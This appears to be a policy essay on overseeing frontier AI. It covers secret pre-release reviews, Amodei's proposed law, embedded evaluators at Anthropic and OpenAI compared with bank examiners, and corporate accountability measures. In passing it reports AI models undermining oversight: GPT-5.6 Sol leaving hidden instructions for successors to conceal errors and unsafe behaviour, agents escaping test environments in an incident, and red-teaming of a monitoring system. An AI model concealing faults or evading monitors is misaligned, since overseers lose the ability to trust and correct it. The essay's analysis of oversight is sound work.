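De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret. Published tests could show an attacker what defenders worry about, and a developer could train a model to do well on them. But these risks don't explain why the deadlines, outcomes and criteria for early access must also be secret. The government long published the key lengths at which encryption exports required a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A threshold for AI would be harder to write, because no single number captures what a model can do, but the government could still publish rough criteria that told developers when to expect a review.

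Other critics think the order is too weak. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that it still lets companies release powerful models, JURIST reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if developers don't take part, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would give spies and criminals a new target.

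Both groups of critics may be right. The review has no published limits for a developer that cooperates, and the law that might be used against one that doesn't may not cover remote access. A statute could fix both problems by making the review compulsory and limiting what officials may do in it.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic asked for a power of this kind while protesting against the June order. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, which would rely on outside assessments and include protection against political favouritism.

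In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators based inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under his plan, the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

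The proposed wait and the power over training would cover a period that Executive Order 14409 largely misses. The order's 30 days of access come just before a developer shares a model with partners, often after months of internal use. An official who could act earlier might prevent more harm, but would also have to judge a system that its developers were still trying to understand.

Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The worry has some basis, since audits and resident evaluators would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. A government that relied on the leading laboratories for its tests, computing power and expertise might also come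 to see safety as they do.

The objection is weaker against the waiting period. Only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, so the rule would mostly slow the leaders and give their competitors time to catch up. Congress could also apply the costlier duties only to companies above a certain size, as California did with its $500 million limit.

Sacks's position is also awkward because he defended the Fable order, which used export rules to remove a model he thought dangerous. He therefore accepts that the government sometimes has to stop a model. His approach lets officials act quickly against a danger that no legislator foresaw, but it also lets them treat one company more harshly than another. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Amodei's approach would limit officials' discretion, though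 it would still require trust in whoever decided that a training run was too risky.

### What officials would need to know about internal use

An official can't block a training run without knowing about it. SB 53 gives California some information about what happens inside AI laboratories. According to Latham & Watkins, developers must normally report to the state every three months, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public doesn't see these summaries. The whole Hugging Face incident, from the agents' first messages to OpenAI's announcement, could have fallen between two summaries, though a separate duty to report critical incidents would have applied once OpenAI recognised the incident as critical.

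Researchers have proposed more specific disclosures. Belfield proposes giving an official a list of facts about a planned run before training begins, when stopping it costs least. Charnock and colleagues propose questions about models already in use inside a company, covering tests of a model's monitors and expert checks of its work. The answers would be more useful than a general assurance that monitoring is in place, because an outsider could compare them from one quarter to the next.

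Delaney and colleagues also recommend that developers consider what their own staff could do. A report limited to Heron's behaviour could describe a model that never exceeded its permissions but omit that 300 employees could copy its weights or use a version without safeguards.

A regulator could receive details that would be unsafe to publish, but California gets only the developer's own summary. Such a summary can present the company too favorably, as METR found with Anthropic's public report. Someone independent of the company would have to see the logs, the test results and the models to check the summary.

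## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories, compared with bank supervisors

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see that kind of material. Dario Amodei called on AI companies to host embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a laboratory with roughly an employee's access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but said the details still needed work.

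Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows that the plan lacks an authority like the one bank examiners work for, which can give the bank orders.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Until recently, they also tended to test only the final version, shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. For example, someone who tests only Heron can't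 find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

Evaluators on site still need enough time to review the material. The METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

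### What Anthropic has delivered

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when a question requires them. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

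METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the hidden text. These terms are much better than those for METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, when the company could have vetoed publication of the review. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

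Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face. So far, Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise only with METR's team of six.

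### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Team and length | What it will test | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and saved copies from training, training data, monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
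| METR | Not disclosed | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, team size not disclosed | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
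| Goodfire | Not disclosed | Unwanted behaviour that shows up inside a model during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research studies whether AI models undermine safeguards, which is a practical concern. While GPT-5.6 Sol was in training, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the subject into four questions: whether training rewards a model for undermining safeguards, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried while staff were using it, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

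OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. The rule for conversations is stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learns in them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, but the logs for that week are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the story. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but the public won't learn that the monitor was off.

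Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which is a serious gap given how much harm internal use can do. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release.

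#### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

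Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi reports that OpenAI's stated grounds for the three dismissals involved improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

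Apollo has also complained about limited access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't independent if its subject controls much of what the investigators see. thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An outsider studying release decisions would most want to know that, including what the Safety Advisory Group recommended about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI and Transluce intend to examine a related question, how test results inform releases, in a follow-up of about eight weeks in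 early 2027.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilots may support those commitments, but the accord is a different commitment from Altman's. The lack of standards also doesn't explain the narrow terms very well, because Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier, when there were no standards either.

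Narrow assessments can still find problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The pilots may well be similarly useful, as long as nobody treats their results as a judgement on the whole company.

### How bank supervision works

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says regulators put examiners inside banks because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, and because the public may bear much of the loss if it fails. Anthropic concedes that the parallel with AI laboratories is imperfect.

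The examiners' pay comes from the state or from a compulsory levy, so a bank can't stop paying someone whose findings it dislikes. This protection is weaker if the bank can choose its supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed the legal form of its bank, which moved it to a federal supervisor that had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw. Countrywide had to sell itself the following year, and Congress later abolished the supervisor.

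An examiner who finds a problem usually asks the bank about it first. If the answer is poor, the supervisor can send a warning letter, then issue an order. It can freeze a product, block payments to shareholders, make the bank raise more capital and, as a last resort, withdraw its licence. The early steps resolve most problems because the bank knows what may follow. The law obliges the bank to comply even if it disagrees.

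Like bank examiners, METR's staff at Anthropic have desks on site and much of the same access, but they cannot give the company orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore call such evaluators auditors. They also object that evaluators may depend on the laboratory for money. That seems a smaller problem here, since Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. The evaluators depend more on the laboratory's permission to enter. OpenAI chose the four organisations and decides on each request for more access, so an evaluator who hopes for a second, broader pilot has a reason not to embarrass the company in the first.

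Bank examiners also work mostly in secret, because a published warning could cause the panic they are trying to prevent. They can do so because they have ways other than publication to make a bank change. An embedded evaluator's main power is to publish, so the rules on redaction matter far more in AI than they would in banking.

Security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who draw on decades of supervisory practice.

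### Credit Suisse, and the use of powers

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad legal powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them. By its own count, it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest measure. In March 2023 customers withdrew their money so quickly that the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's sale to UBS over a weekend. FINMA afterwards asked for stronger tools, including the power to impose fines.

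A supervisor has good reasons to hesitate before using its strongest power. Closing a bank of that size could have set off a wider panic, so the threat was never very believable. A supervisor that could only shut down all of a laboratory's training would face a similar problem, especially if the government feared losing ground to China. OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2023, when their main power was to dismiss the chief executive. A supervisor that could suspend Heron's access to the training system for a week would probably act sooner.

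### Supervision without a capital ratio

Bank supervisors also have agreed numerical standards. A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under international rules, a bank's strongest kind of capital must equal at least 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. Another 2.5 percentage points serve as a buffer, and a bank that uses part of it must limit its payments to shareholders.

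Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $60 billion and capital of $6 billion, a ratio of 10 percent. A loss of $2.4 billion lowers the ratio to about 6 percent, and the limits on payments begin. Another loss of $1.2 billion lowers it to about 4 percent, below the minimum. The bank may dispute how the supervisor values its loans, but they don't have to argue about whether 4 percent is too low.

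AI has no comparable measure. If a supervisor tried to stop Heron, the company could contest both the limit and the measurement. For example, METR's estimate was too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerated research, so it could not have supported a compulsory halt.

A supervisor could still begin with fairly clear questions, such as whether agents have left their test environment and whether staff ran the tests they had planned, and add measures of capability as they improve. Banking also took a long time to develop numerical standards. The first international capital standard dates from 1988, long after American banks began supervising one another by agreement.

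Supervisors can also rely too much on the numbers. Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of about 14 percent at the end of 2022, and four days before the sale the Swiss authorities announced that the bank met the requirements. It had enough capital but had lost its customers' trust, which the ratio doesn't measure. AI supervisors might make the same mistake with a model that passes every agreed test.

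### Internal auditors who report to the board

Some proposals would change the company itself. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's procedures work as its managers claim. They report to a committee of the board, so managers can't easily suppress a bad finding. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that such auditors could give an AI developer's directors a more accurate picture of its risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach.

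An auditor at Heron's company could have compared the test plan with the test report and told the board about the missing weeks. An auditor could also read the staff's internal messages, which OpenAI's embedded assessors can't, and would remain after a six-week pilot ended.

Schuett acknowledges that managers can capture internal auditors, and that the benefit depends on having people who recognise bad practice. In AI, finding those people is the harder problem. An auditor with a background in finance can confirm that testers spent four weeks on Heron, but not that their tests would have revealed deception. The few people who can judge that mostly work as researchers, often on the models that need auditing. An internal audit would therefore give the board better information, mainly about whether staff followed the rules, but would not change who has authority.

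### A named owner for each risk

A company can also make one person responsible for each serious danger. At Heron's company, the head of security might answer for the risk that someone steals the weights, and another executive might answer for the risk that Heron sabotages research. An engineer on the night shift would then know whom to call, and each executive would have a personal reason to ask about problems before anyone called.

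Britain has used a similar idea in banking since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and a regulator can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, asked for rules of this kind after Credit Suisse collapsed.

Naming an owner improves the flow of information, but the owner has no authority unless the company grants it. A head of security who can't refuse to let training begin is there to take the blame for a decision that others make. With the power to refuse, the head of security may be too cautious, because they will suffer for a theft but not for a delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. The researchers would judge a decision by what the person knew and how they handled objections, even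 if it turned out badly.

People with separate responsibilities, like OpenAI's three research leaders, could also each find their own part of a problem acceptable, so the chief executive would still have to take responsibility for the problem as a whole.

### Decision records, an outside stop and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues go furthest, proposing three measures for companies to adopt in stages. A laboratory could begin alone by publishing how it makes decisions. Later, it would give an outsider power over some of those decisions by contract, and a law would make the arrangement last.

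#### A record of every consequential decision

The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read all of it. The public would get a summary that named the person who decided and anyone who had overridden a warning, but not those who objected. AI agents would have records too, and each agent would need a named owner, a written purpose, permissions limited to that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it.

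A lawyer would probably be the first to object to keeping this record. California is suing OpenAI over what it knew about its agents, and a page showing that an executive had overridden a warning would be excellent evidence for the state. Companies might respond by discouraging written warnings or by filling the record with trivial objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a company can use a good record to defend a reasonable decision that ended badly. That is true only if courts and journalists also distinguish bad decisions from bad outcomes, and after a disaster they may not. The record adds a great deal of information and somewhat restrains people who know their names will be on it, but it gives nobody a new power to block a decision.

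#### A supervisor who can stop things

The second measure also adds authority. An independent team would work inside each laboratory, paid from a fund that all the participating companies contributed to. It would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person who didn't report to the chief executive could forbid any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents work outside a closed environment.

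A laboratory that signed such a contract alone would let an outsider stop it while its competitors continued, and Anthropic has already abandoned its commitment to pause for much the same reason. If the competitors signed together, they might have to convince competition authorities that they weren't simply agreeing to hold back products. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. But those banks had a strong reason to cooperate, because a panic at one could drain deposits from the others within days. AI companies share a weaker interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring harsh regulation on all of them.

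The supervisor would also need enough evidence to justify a stop, and without agreed measures it is hard to define how much is enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the standard of evidence to the contract. If the companies negotiate the contract, they could set the standard so high that the supervisor never meets it, or write the list of actions so narrowly that it never applies.

#### Time to build and time to check

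For each new model, a laboratory would publish how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Readers could compare the two times to see whether reviews were falling behind development.

Suppose Heron's company finishes a new model every 120 days and a full review takes 150. If one team does all the reviews, one after another, it finishes reviewing the first model 30 days after the second is ready. The delay grows with each generation, and the team finishes reviewing the fourth model on the day the sixth is ready. By then, the fourth may have written much of the code for its successors. Extra teams could stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end 30 days after the next model was ready.

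A laboratory could easily fake its speed, though, by starting the building clock late or leaving the hardest questions out of the review. A review's speed also does not show how good it is, so publishing the times might reward speed rather than quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and treat the clocks as warning signs. They want the supervisor to keep both clocks and each laboratory to announce beforehand which parts of the review it must finish before taking the next step.

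The clocks alone add only information. They would also give the supervisor authority if it could enforce the laboratory's rule about what must come first. In the example, requiring each review to end before the next model goes into internal use would delay every new model by at least 30 days, and the company could shorten the wait by paying for faster reviews.
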